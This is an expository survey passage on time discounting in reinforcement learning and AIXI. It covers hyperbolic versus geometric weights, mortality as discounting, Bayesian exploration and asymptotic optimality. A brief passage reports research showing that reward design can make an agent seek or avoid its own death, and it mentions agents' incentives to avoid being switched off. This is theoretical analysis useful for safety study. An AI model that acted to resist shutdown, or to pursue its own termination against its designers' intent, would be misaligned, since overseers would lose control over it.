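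For example, suppose κ = 1 and an agent can have $100 now or $110 one step later. With a hyperbola fixed to step 0, step 1 has half the weight of step 0, so the agent takes the $100 if the offer comes at step 0. Step 10 has 10/11 of the weight of step 9, so the agent is indifferent if the offer comes at step 9, and it waits for the $110 if the offer comes any later. An agent with sliding weights takes the $100 whenever the offer comes.

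Schultheis and colleagues criticise the earlier method because a policy that ignores time can't model "preference reversals", but the term covers two different patterns. Their agent treats early and late offers differently, yet it keeps its plans. The people in the experiments Lattimore and Hutter describe planned to wait for the $110 and then took the $100, as the agent with sliding weights does. Inconsistent weights are therefore needed to predict such people, but should be avoided in an agent that is meant to carry out its plans.

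Plain hyperbolic weights also have an infinite sum, so an endless stream of equal rewards has infinite value. Schultheis and colleagues show that raising the hyperbola to a power above 1 makes the value finite for bounded rewards. Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only tasks that end.

### Measuring the effect of consistency

In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) compared the two approaches on 50 Atari games. Their agent also combines estimates for several discount factors, but it always measures the hyperbolic discount from the start of the game. It does this by giving more weight over time to its long-term estimates, which have the higher discount factors. For example, if the estimates for 0.5 and 0.99 have equal weight at the start, the second has 99.9% of the total weight after ten steps, because 0.5¹⁰ is so small.

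| Moghimi and colleagues' consistent agent compared with | Games in which it scored higher | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding hyperbolic agent | 39 of 50 | 18% |
| Sliding hyperbolic agent that also sees the time | 33 of 50 | 8% |
| Geometric agent with γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51% |
| Agent that learns several horizons but acts on the largest γ | 36 of 50 | 17% |

The second comparison is the most informative about consistency because some of the improvement over the ordinary sliding agent could come from knowing the time. Giving the sliding agent this information reduced the mean improvement from 40% to 16%. The remaining advantage suggests that fixing the weights helps.

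Consistency itself may not be the cause, because the consistent agent also becomes more patient during a game, and patience alone could raise its score. The agent that acts on the largest γ is patient from the start and still did worse, but this is only a partial check because that agent couldn't observe the time. The results also come from only three runs per game, with a fifth of the usual training, and exclude five particularly difficult games.

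Moghimi and colleagues designed their method for agents that care about risk as well as time. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid must choose one of six goals at different distances, and some of the goals are gambles. If the agent cares only about the expected reward, switching from geometric weights (γ = 0.8) to hyperbolic weights (κ = 1) makes it choose a nearer goal. If it strongly dislikes risk, the same switch makes it choose a more distant one. Hyperbolic weights fall faster than geometric ones over the first few steps and more slowly later on. They therefore raise the value of the nearest gamble relative to the next nearest, and the value of the most distant goal, which is fairly safe, relative to a completely safe one at a medium distance.

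In another experiment by Moghimi and colleagues, an investor can pay for one goal halfway through a period and another, worth twice as much, at the end. Over 30 steps, a geometric investor with γ = 0.99 chose the early goal in about 28% of runs and a hyperbolic one in about 44%. They see this as a preference reversal that geometric discounting can't capture, but it shows that the hyperbolic investor was more impatient, and a lower γ could have had the same effect. The hyperbolic investor gives the late date 70% of the weight of the early one, as would a geometric investor with γ of about 0.976.

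Other researchers let the agent learn which horizon to use. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on three grid tasks in succession. It learned values for ten discount factors and a rule for weighting them in each situation. It scored between 36 and 40 out of 40 points, comparable to the best fixed discount factor for each task. But the rule did not reliably find the right horizon. In the last task, it favoured poorly performing discount factors in five of the ten runs.

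Samiei and colleagues train the combined estimate to predict the undiscounted total reward for the episode. This objective is consistent because it gives every step the same weight at all times. The ten discount factors serve only to estimate that total, so the agent can weight them differently in different situations without necessarily changing its plans.

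## Uncertain lifetime and death

So far, discounting has been a choice about how much later rewards should count. It can also follow from the risk that the agent will die before it receives them.

Suppose an agent receives its reward at each step and then dies with probability 1 − γ, whatever it does. Death pays nothing. The agent doesn't discount and simply wants the largest possible total. It will still be alive j steps from now with probability γʲ, so a reward r at that point adds γʲr to its expected total. If r₀ is the reward now and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards it will get later if it is alive, the expected total is

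r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An immortal agent with geometric discounting maximises the same sum, so the same policies are best for both. The mortal agent's expected life is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Half of these agents die within 69 steps, which is also the half-weight horizon for this γ.

Mortality therefore gives the agent in Hutter's postponement example a reason to stop. With a 10% chance of death after each step, it should stop at step 4, as an immortal agent with γ = 0.9 should.

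Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965) brought this idea into the theory of saving. It also applies when the reward, rather than the agent, may disappear. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may arrive at any moment and eat them all. If the crows are equally likely to come at any time, the bird should discount the berries geometrically, at the crows' arrival rate.

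The equivalence holds only for expected totals. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step, the immortal agent's discounted value is exactly 100. The mortal agent's total averages 100, but about 10% of such agents die within ten steps and about 5% live for more than 300. This difference matters to a risk-averse agent.

### Any survival curve is a discount function

The chance of death can vary over time. If S(t) is the probability that the agent is still alive at step t, its expected total reward is the sum of the rewards weighted by S(t), so S is its discount function. Conversely, we can interpret any discount function as a survival curve if its weights γₜ never increase and shrink to zero. We divide all the weights by the first one so that the survival probability starts at 1. An agent alive at step t then has a probability of 1 − γₜ₊₁/γₜ of dying right after that step.

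Under this interpretation, the ratio Γₜ/γₜ is the expected number of steps left for an agent alive at step t, including step t itself. Hutter used this ratio to relate discounted value to average reward.

| Discount function, fixed to the agent's age | Chance of dying right after step t | Expected steps left at step t |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime m | 0 before step m, then 1 | m − t + 1 |
| Geometric | 1 − γ | 1/(1 − γ) |
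| Quadratic | 2/(t + 2) | t + 1 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + κt) from t = 0 | κ/(1 + κ(t + 1)) | Infinite |

An agent with quadratic weights acts as if two-thirds of agents died after their first step. At step 1, it expects to live for two steps, which is why it pressed the button that gave a reward of 1 and then nothing. At step 100, it has a 2% chance of dying before the next step and expects to live for 101 steps. In humans, by contrast, the risk of death rises with age after childhood.

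Not every discount function can be interpreted as a survival probability. The weights of the universal discount rise and fall, whereas the probability of still being alive can't increase over time. Under this interpretation, an agent with a moving horizon of h steps would have to believe at every step that it was certain to die after the next h steps, however long it had already survived.

### An unknown death rate

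Geometric discounting assumes that the agent knows its death rate exactly. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, examined what happens when it doesn't. Suppose time is continuous and the death rate is a constant λ, so the agent survives until time t with probability e^(−λt). The agent doesn't know λ, but it gives each possible value the prior density (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ). This is an exponential distribution with mean κ. To find the overall chance of surviving until time t, we average e^(−λt) over all values of λ from zero upwards:

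∫ (1/κ) e^(−λ/κ) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/κ) ÷ (1/κ + t) = 1/(1 + κt)

The result is the hyperbolic discount function. It falls steeply at first because agents with high death rates die early, then flattens because most of the survivors have low death rates. Fedus and colleagues approximated hyperbolic discounting with a neural network by averaging γʲ evenly over all γ between 0 and 1, which is the same calculation with κ = 1. They suggest that training with a given discount function prepares an agent for the corresponding risks of death, even if it never meets those risks during training.

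Shwartz (2001) argues in *Death and Discounting* that an objective that adds up several discounted costs, each with its own discount factor, generally describes a process about which the agent has only partial information, although it may seem to describe one with several time scales. In Sozou's case, the agent does not know its own death rate.

Surviving gives an agent evidence that its death rate is low. If Sozou's agent survives until time t, its distribution over the death rate λ should still be exponential, but with the mean reduced from κ to κ/(1 + κt). With κ = 0.2 per day, the expected death rate falls to about 0.03 per day after 30 days.

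This updating keeps the agent's plans consistent. In the earlier choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, with κ = 0.2, the agent plans to wait for the $110. If it is alive after 30 days, its chance of surviving one more day is 7/7.2, or about 97%. The $110 is then worth about $107, so it still waits. The sliding hyperbolic agent from the previous section took the $100 because it reused its original distribution over λ without updating on having survived 30 days.

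Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proved that an agent that weights future rewards by its chance of being alive to receive them makes consistent plans, whatever the shape of its survival curve S. An agent alive at time t has a chance S(s)/S(t) of being alive at a later time s. Updating on its survival to t therefore divides all the remaining weights by S(t), so their ratios don't change, as consistency requires. If the agent also discounts the future for reasons unrelated to death, and this discounting depends only on the delay, it must be geometric for the plans to stay consistent.

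A person who would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30, may therefore be consistent. Halevy wrote that all the experiments he knew of had questioned people at a single point in time, so they had not observed anyone abandoning a plan. Some people may choose the immediate money because they doubt that the experimenter will pay later. Halevy cites a study in which children chose delayed rewards more often after researchers had strengthened their trust in the person making the promise.

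However, an unknown death rate can't explain why some people actually change their minds. Dasgupta and Maskin discuss people who save for Christmas at the start of the year and then spend the money on a summer holiday. In Sozou's model, savings seem safer the longer they survive, so these people should become more patient as Christmas approaches.

Dasgupta and Maskin propose that the uncertainty is about when a reward will arrive. Suppose the blackbird chooses between raspberries and blackberries, which have more calories but usually ripen later. Either fruit may ripen early. Each day that neither ripens, early ripening becomes less likely, and this lowers the value of the blackberries more because they are the larger reward. The bird may eventually switch to the raspberries, which is the right choice given what it has learned.

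Learning about one's death rate can outweigh the effect of ageing on the expected rate. In Halevy's demographic model, each person's risk of death grows exponentially with age, but people start with different risks and don't know their own. With an exponential prior over this starting risk, the expected death rate falls with age if it starts above the growth rate of each person's risk. For example, if each person's risk grows continuously at a rate of 0.1 per year and the average starts at 0.2 per year, the average among survivors falls to about 0.12 after ten years and approaches 0.1, although every individual's risk keeps rising.

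This condition is hard to meet for human death. A young adult's risk of dying is well below 1% per year, far lower than the rate at which that risk grows with age, so an exponential prior won't produce a falling death rate. The model is more convincing when the risk is that someone will break a promise.

Mortality doesn't always make totals finite either. With an exponential prior over the death rate, Sozou's agent is certain to die eventually, but its expected lifetime is infinite because death rates near zero, which lead to very long lives, are too likely. The expected lifetime is finite with the hyperbola raised to a power above 1 that Schultheis and colleagues use. This function comes from a gamma prior over the death rate, which includes the exponential as a special case.

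### Where the equivalence fails

If the agent's actions affect its chance of death, no single discount function can represent its mortality. Suppose a mining robot can work slowly, with a reward of 1 per step and a 1% chance of destruction after each step, or fast, with a reward of 3 and a 5% chance. Working slowly gives an expected life of 100 steps and an expected total reward of 100, while working fast gives 20 steps and a total of 60. The robot should therefore work slowly, but an agent that applied the same discount weights to both options would prefer to work fast whatever the weights, because working fast earns three times as much at every step.

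We can handle this case by adding a state called "dead", which the robot can never leave and where the reward is 0 at every step, and letting the robot maximise its total undiscounted reward. The robot then takes into account how each action affects its survival.

The zero point of the rewards now matters. Suppose we subtract 1 from every reward the robot earns while it works and leave the reward for being dead at 0. The total is then 0 for working slowly and 2 × 20 = 40 for working fast, so the robot should work fast. The subtraction lowers the slow policy's total more because the robot lives longer under that policy. With a fixed chance of death, it would have lowered every policy's total by the same amount.

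The equivalence can also fail if the agent cares about what happens after its death. Economists have long studied people who want to leave money to their heirs. *Life cycle insurance, bequest motives and annuity loads* (2023) traces this work back to Yaari. Suppose a man has a 90% chance of surviving the year and must choose between $100 now and $110 in a year. If he places no value on money left after his death, the later payment is worth 0.9 × 110 = $99, so he takes the $100. If he values a dollar left to his heirs at half a dollar, the later payment is worth 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 55 = $104.50, so he waits.

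A fixed bequest would have no such effect if the agent's death rate is the same whatever it does, because every policy then leads to the same expected bequest. A bequest affects the agent's choices only if the agent can change the size or timing of the payment.

### The missing probability in AIXI

AIXI predicts its next percept with a mixture of all computable environments. Some of the programs in the mixture compute forever without printing another percept. Because of the halting problem, no algorithm can identify and remove all of these programs.

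Suppose three programs fit the history so far. One has weight 0.6 and predicts percept x, another has weight 0.3 and predicts percept y, and a third has weight 0.1 and never prints anything again. The mixture gives x a probability of 0.6 and y a probability of 0.3, so the total is 0.9 and a probability of 0.1 is missing. In general, the loss after a given history and action a is

L = 1 − Σ ξ(e | history, a)

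where the sum runs over all possible next percepts e.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret L as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die at this step. They argue that a policy, by definition, picks an action only after a history that ends with a percept, so an agent that receives no percept can never act again. Death therefore has a meaning even for an agent that the theory places outside its environment.

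In a more familiar model of death, the agent enters a state that it can never leave. To compare this with death as missing probability, we can add a "death percept" to the environment and give it exactly the missing probability, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Once this percept occurs, it repeats forever with a reward of 0.

Every policy has the same value in both environments. The value is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by its weight and probability. Adding the death percept adds only terms with a reward of 0 and leaves the other terms unchanged. An agent like AIXI therefore behaves as if death gave a reward of 0 forever, even though death is not part of its definition.

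This result requires a value that counts each reward when the agent receives it. The AIXI formula in the first section multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the probability that percepts continue until step m. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 now, has a 50% chance of receiving no more percepts, and gets only rewards of 0 if it survives. Counting each reward on receipt gives a value of 1. The AIXI formula gives ½, because it leaves out all the rewards of an agent that dies before step m. The two calculations agree if the percept probabilities always sum to 1.

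### From avoiding death to seeking it

Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its true environment. They assume that the agent always has at least one action with a nonzero value.

- If rewards are never negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. Death has a value of 0, and some other action has a positive value.
- If rewards are always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Death still has a value of 0, and staying alive has a negative value.

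Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can therefore turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting 1 from every reward would not change the agent's behaviour. Here it can, because the subtraction affects only the rewards the agent receives while alive, as it did for the mining robot. If the designer adds an explicit death state and subtracts 1 from its reward too, the agent's behaviour stays the same.

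The theorems cover only actions that lead to certain death. An agent with positive rewards may still accept some risk of death for a larger reward. If rewards can be positive or negative, whether the agent should avoid death depends on its prospects, and it should choose death if every way of staying alive has a negative value.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could make an agent destroy itself once it became capable enough. They admit that such an agent would itself be dangerous. A later section discusses how an agent's objective affects its incentive to avoid being switched off.

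### What a survivor believes about its mortality

AIXI has to estimate its chance of death from experience, but it can never observe its own death. Martin and colleagues compared a risky environment with a "normalised" version, in which the agent can't die and the probabilities of the percepts are scaled up to sum to 1. They proved that AIXI's belief in the risky environment, relative to the normalised one, never rises and falls every time the agent survives a step on which it could have died.

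For example, suppose an agent starts with equal belief in two environments that differ only in their risk of death: one is safe, and the other kills the agent with 1% probability at each step. The agent initially estimates its chance of death at 0.5% per step. After surviving 100 steps, it gives the risky environment a probability of about 27%, and its estimate has fallen to 0.27%. After 500 steps, the estimate is below 0.01%.

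If the environment really is risky, the chance of dying at each step is still 1%. Of 1,000 agents, about 366 survive the first 100 steps and about 7 survive 500. These survivors are badly overconfident about their safety. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, because the agent only ever sees histories in which it has survived.

The updating itself is correct. If we placed half of a large group of agents in each environment, about 27% of those alive after 100 steps would be in the risky one, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there. The same kind of updating kept Sozou's agent consistent.

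Martin and colleagues also proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death goes to zero in the limit, whether the environment is safe or risky. The estimate approaches the truth if the environment is safe, but moves away from it if there is a constant 1% risk of death. An agent facing that risk will almost certainly die long before it reaches any limit, so the practical danger is that it becomes more confident that it is safe while it is still alive.

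An agent that avoids all danger doesn't become overconfident in this way. Suppose it always walks along a safe path instead of jumping off a cliff, which would certainly kill it. On the path, the risky environment and its normalised version make the same predictions, so the agent's experience gives it no reason to favour either. It may therefore go on believing that a jump would kill it. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI can become sure that it will live forever without becoming sure that it is immortal.

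### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program may stop making predictions just because it models the environment poorly. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next.

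Under this reading, the mixture represents a whole set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Each distribution in the set assigns the missing probability to possible futures in a different way. To get a single value for a policy, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalised average for probabilities that don't add up. In this setting it equals the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives:

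value = min E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …]

The agent therefore assumes that whenever its model makes no prediction, the worst possible rewards will follow. If the lowest possible reward is 0, it assumes a reward of 0 forever, just as it does when the missing probability is read as the probability of death. Wyeth and Hutter proved that each policy then has the same value under both readings, so AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1 behaves identically under either one.

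They can disagree if the lowest reward isn't 0. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent has a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. Each time the agent takes the risky action, there is a 50% chance that the environment returns no percept, then or ever again. The discount weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the agent always takes the risky action, it receives the reward of 2 at step t with probability (½)ᵗ. Under the death reading, it gets nothing otherwise, so the policy is worth

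2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔

Under the ignorance reading, the worst outcome after a missing percept is a reward of 1 at every step. The risky policy therefore gives a reward of 2 with probability (½)ᵗ and 1 otherwise, so its value is 1 + ⅓ = 4/3. The agent should now always take the risky action, because even the worst case is as good as taking the safe action.

We can also subtract the same number from both rewards and recalculate.

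| Rewards for the safe and risky actions | Always safe, either reading | Always risky, death reading | Always risky, ignorance reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | ⅔ | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | −⅔ |

Under the ignorance reading, the risky policy is better by ⅓ however the rewards are shifted. Shifting the rewards shifts the worst case by the same amount, so it can't change the ranking of policies. An agent with only negative rewards has no special reason to seek out missing probability, because it expects the lowest reward to follow. Under the death reading, the ranking depends on where the designer sets the zero point of the reward scale.

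The ignorance reading is instead sensitive to which rewards the designer lists as possible. If we add a reward of 0 to the list in the first row of the table, the worst case becomes 0 and the risky policy is worth ⅔ again, even if no action ever leads to that reward.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Another option is to ignore the missing probability and rescale the rest to sum to 1. In the example, the risky policy would then be worth 2, as if the agent were certain to receive every reward. Rescaling would be a serious mistake if the risk of death were real.

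Under the death reading, a designer can give any utility to a history that ends, including one that depends on what the agent achieved before it died. Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet integral can't express some of these preferences. For example, a designer might want an agent to prefer dying after finishing its work to living on with the work undone. Under the ignorance reading, the point where a history ends is always a gap in the agent's knowledge and gets the value of the worst possible future, so the designer can't express this preference by choosing a value for that point.

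## Learning an unknown environment under different horizons

An agent that doesn't know its environment can often learn more about it by giving up some reward now. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the agent can use what it learns.

Suppose an agent pulls the arm of one of two slot machines at each step. It knows that the old arm always gives a reward of 0.9. The new arm either always gives 1, with probability 0.1, or always gives 0. One pull of the new arm shows which. If it gives 1, the agent should stay with it, and if it gives 0, the agent should go back to the old arm.

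Trying the new arm gives an expected immediate reward of 0.1 instead of 0.9, an expected loss of 0.8. But the agent also has a 10% chance of receiving 0.1 more at every later step, an expected gain of 0.01 per step. The total gain exceeds the loss only if more than 80 steps follow, so an agent with a fixed lifetime should try the new arm if more than 81 steps remain, including the current one. It should do so immediately, because any delay leaves less time to benefit.

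For a geometric agent, all later steps together have γ/(1 − γ) times the weight of the current step. This is more than 80 if γ is above 80/81, or about 0.988. An agent with γ = 0.99 tries the new arm at once, but an agent with γ = 0.98 doesn't. The second agent learns nothing from the old arm, and its effective horizon never changes, so it pulls the old arm at every later step, even if the new one would have given 1 every time.

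With the quadratic weights 1/(t(t + 1)), the later steps have t times the weight of step t. After step 80, trying the new arm is better than never trying it, but it is better still to wait a little longer. Compared with never trying, a try at step t adds

(0.01t − 0.8) ÷ (t(t + 1))

to the expected weighted sum of rewards, and this is largest at steps 160 and 161. The cost of a try falls on a single step, so its weight shrinks faster with age than the weight of the benefits, which are spread over all later steps. The agent's weights are consistent, so it keeps to its plan and tries the arm at one of these two steps.

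The agent with γ = 0.98 acts optimally under its own discounting. But if the new arm is good, the agent will never do as well as one that knew this from the start.

### Self-optimising policies

In his 2002 paper, Hutter calls a policy self-optimising in a class of environments if its value converges to the best possible value in every environment in the class. We'll call an agent Bayesian if, like AIXI, it maximises its expected reward under a weighted mixture of the environments it considers possible. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising in a class, the Bayesian agent's policy is too.

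To prove this for a fixed lifetime, suppose some policy falls short of the best average reward by at most Δ in every environment. Its average shortfall over the mixture is then at most Δ. The Bayesian agent maximises average value over the mixture, so its average shortfall is also at most Δ. If the true environment has weight w in the mixture, the agent's shortfall there is at most Δ/w. For example, Δ = 0.001 and w = 0.1 give a bound of 0.01. If Δ shrinks to zero as the lifetime grows, so does Δ/w.

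Hutter applied this to ergodic MDPs, which he defines as MDPs where some policy visits every state infinitely often. A simple policy works here. An agent with a lifetime of m steps acts randomly for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates how the environment responds, and then follows the best policy for its estimates. Ignoring constant factors, an agent with a million steps explores for 10,000 of them, about 1% of its life, and its estimates then have errors of about 1%.

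With discounting, Hutter's result for ergodic MDPs requires the ratio of each weight to the previous one to approach 1. Quadratic weights meet this condition, so the agent can explore for longer and longer periods that hold a shrinking share of its remaining weight. Geometric weights fail it because the ratio is always γ. In the two-arm example, the agent with γ = 0.99 explored, but it wouldn't have if the new arm had only a 1% chance of being good. It would then have needed more than 890 later steps to make up for the reward it expected to lose by trying the arm, and its later steps together have only 99 times the weight of the current one.

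Some classes of environments have no self-optimising policy. In an example known as "heaven or hell", the agent goes left or right at the first step. In one environment, going left leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and going right leads to 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped, and the agent can't tell in advance which environment it is in. Whichever way it goes, it gets 0 in one of them. If it tosses a coin, it averages ½ in each, whereas the best policy for each environment gets 1. A longer life doesn't help, because the agent can't undo its first action.

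### Asymptotic optimality

Under a weaker standard, past mistakes don't count. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compare an agent's value with the best value still achievable given its history. They call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the *average* gap over the agent's life so far does. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of time they take up shrinks to zero.

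In heaven or hell, every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, because nothing the agent does after the first step makes any difference.

Hutter's discounted version of self-optimisation also ignores past mistakes, but it requires good results after every possible history, including those the agent would never produce. Suppose the agent in the heaven or hell example can put off its choice. After a million steps of waiting, no policy can do well in both environments, so none is self-optimising. A policy that goes left at step 1 is still asymptotically optimal because it never waits.

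Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. Their proof starts with an environment in which going up gives a reward of ½ and going down gives 0. In this environment, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop making runs of downward moves long enough to account for a quarter of the remaining discount weight.

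Suppose the environment is changed after the agent's last long run, so that one more long run would unlock a reward of 1 for every later step down. The agent never makes another long run, so it never notices the change. Its value stays at ½ or less, while going down would be worth at least ¾.

Weak asymptotic optimality is possible only for some discount functions. Lattimore and Hutter proved that it is impossible with quadratic weights. They use a similar construction in which going down loses less reward, but the agent must keep going down from some step t to step 2t to unlock the larger reward. A quadratic agent looks far enough ahead for this reward to matter. If it keeps making such runs, it spends a fixed share of its life on them and its average gap doesn't shrink to zero, but if it stops, it can miss the larger reward forever.

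With geometric weights, a weakly asymptotically optimal policy does exist. Lattimore and Hutter's policy goes through a list of all the environments in the class and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step t, it also starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/t, choosing its actions by coin toss for log t steps. In its first million steps, it starts about 14 bursts and spends roughly a hundred steps exploring.

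Suppose the agent has settled on the wrong environment and is losing value because of it. If it took the truly optimal actions for some fixed number of steps h, it would see something that its chosen environment rules out. The bursts eventually become longer than h, and each one then has the same small chance of taking those actions, so one eventually will.

This can take an extremely long time. For γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the remaining discount weight. With natural logarithms, the bursts don't reach that length until about step 10¹⁹⁹, and each burst then has less than a 1 in 10¹³⁸ chance of getting every action right. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that people usually care about an agent's more immediate behaviour.

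They also proved that no deterministic, computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in this class, whatever the discount function. If an agent with two actions follows such a policy, some computable environment can simulate the policy and reward only the action the agent doesn't take. If discounting is replaced with a limit of 1 on the total reward, all the negative results still hold but the positive one doesn't.

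### Why Bayesian agents stop exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it isn't. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Orseau's later work showed that agents with computable horizon functions can fail to learn to act optimally, so a designer can't guarantee success just by making the horizon grow at some computable rate.

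*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of a Bayesian agent that stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent's discount factor is γ = 0.9, and it starts with a 50% belief that the change will never come. It spreads the other 50% over all possible steps, with earlier steps more likely.

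At the start, the agent assigns a 25% probability to the risky action already yielding a reward of 1. A single try is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying, so the agent should explore. If it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0, it then assigns only a 1/103 probability to the change ever happening. Another try at any later step is worth less than 0.46, so it never tries again. If the change happens at step 200, the agent misses half of the available reward for the rest of its life.

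An agent with quadratic weights and the same beliefs would never give up for good. After a failed try at step s, trying once more at any step after 2s + 3 is better than never trying again. By then, the change has had time to happen, and the one step the try uses has a much smaller share of the remaining weight. The longer horizon solves the problem in this example, but Lattimore and Hutter's theorem shows that no agent with these weights can succeed in every computable environment.

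### Priors that keep an agent from learning

An agent that stops exploring can keep a false belief forever. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how badly this can affect AIXI, whose starting beliefs (its prior) depend on the choice of programming language. They proved that if AIXI has a finite lifetime m, some choice of language makes every policy optimal, so AIXI never has a reason to prefer one action to another.

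Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter construct a language in which every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step of the agent's life. If the extra bit for a step is 1, the rest of the program receives the opposite of the agent's action at that step. All combinations of extra bits have equal weight, so the rest of the program is equally likely to receive 0 or 1 whichever action the agent takes. The agent may work out from its percepts that its first action was reversed, but it can't infer from this whether the second will be reversed. It expects the same percepts up to step m whatever it does, and it doesn't care about anything after that.

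Leike and Hutter call this language unnatural because even its shortest program is longer than m bits. It also has to be tailored to the agent's lifetime, so the theorem no longer applies if the agent lives longer and the language stays the same.

Even an agent that lives forever can be misled by a bad prior. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI is almost sure that departing from the policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects this to yield more than some tiny value ε. For example, suppose the policy is always to pull the old arm, and AIXI has learned that this gives 0.9. If ε = 0.01, AIXI expects less than 0.01 from trying the new arm, so it keeps pulling the old one and never learns what the new one gives.

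The result is stronger for a finite lifetime. For any policy, some prior makes that policy the only optimal one for AIXI's whole life. These priors are artificial, but they show that a Bayesian agent's good performance depends on assumptions that its experience may never correct.

### Exploring at random

An agent can avoid getting stuck by exploring at random instead of only when it expects exploration to increase its reward. Random exploration also makes strong asymptotic optimality possible. When a deterministic agent is about to begin a long run of exploration, its value drops because it is certain to complete the run. A randomising agent's value is an average over its possible future actions, so it stays high if exploration is unlikely at every step. Such an agent can still explore infinitely often, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t.

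Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this idea to construct an agent called Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner". Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each planned to teach it as much as possible about its environment. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the expedition's next step, up to a fixed limit. It decides at every step whether to continue, because committing to a long expedition would sharply reduce its value. Its prior leaves it only a finite amount of information to gain, so its probability of exploring falls to zero.

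Cohen and colleagues proved that if Inq's effective horizon is bounded, Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. The proof shows that Inq's predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps ahead. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the next 1,000 steps always hold more than 99.99% of the remaining weight, so accurate predictions for those steps are enough to estimate a policy's value. For a quadratic agent that is a million steps old, the same number of steps holds only about 0.1%, and this share keeps shrinking as the agent ages.

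A growing horizon causes less trouble when an agent predicts the results of its own policy. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use the fact that a Bayesian agent's predictions about the policy it follows become accurate over the entire future. Its estimate of that policy's value therefore converges to the true value whatever the discount function. However, it may never learn the value of actions it doesn't take.

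Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a simpler way to explore at random. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for one effective horizon, and then picks again. In the two-arm example, each pick has a 10% chance of selecting the environment where the new arm is good, so the agent is certain to try that arm eventually, even if γ is too low for a Bayesian agent to try it.

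Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best available value shrinks to zero in every environment the agent considers possible. This holds for every discount function with a finite sum, including quadratic weights, for which Lattimore and Hutter had ruled out weak asymptotic optimality. The two results are compatible because they use different standards. The chance that the agent is in the middle of a long run that loses value at step t can shrink to zero even though such runs keep happening.

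Random exploration can lose a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a problem with one safe arm, which gives a reward slightly below 1, and many unknown arms, of which one gives 1 and the rest give 0. Suppose there are 100 unknown arms, the safe arm gives 0.995, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A Bayesian agent that considers each unknown arm equally likely to be the good one always pulls the safe arm, and loses 0.005 per step compared with the best arm. An agent that uses Thompson sampling and resamples after every pull loses about 50 in total while it looks for the best arm. Its total reward overtakes the Bayesian agent's only after about 10,000 steps.

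### Regret and the speed of a growing horizon

Regret is the total reward, without discounting, that an agent can expect to lose over its first m steps compared with the best policy for its environment. If the agent can fall into a trap, its regret may grow in proportion to m. Leike and colleagues proved that for Thompson sampling, regret grows more slowly than m, so the average loss per step goes to zero, if

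- the environment is recoverable, meaning that an agent that behaves badly at first and then switches to the optimal policy can regain almost all the value it would otherwise have had, with the remaining loss shrinking to zero as the switch comes later,
- the discount weights are positive and never increase, and
- the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

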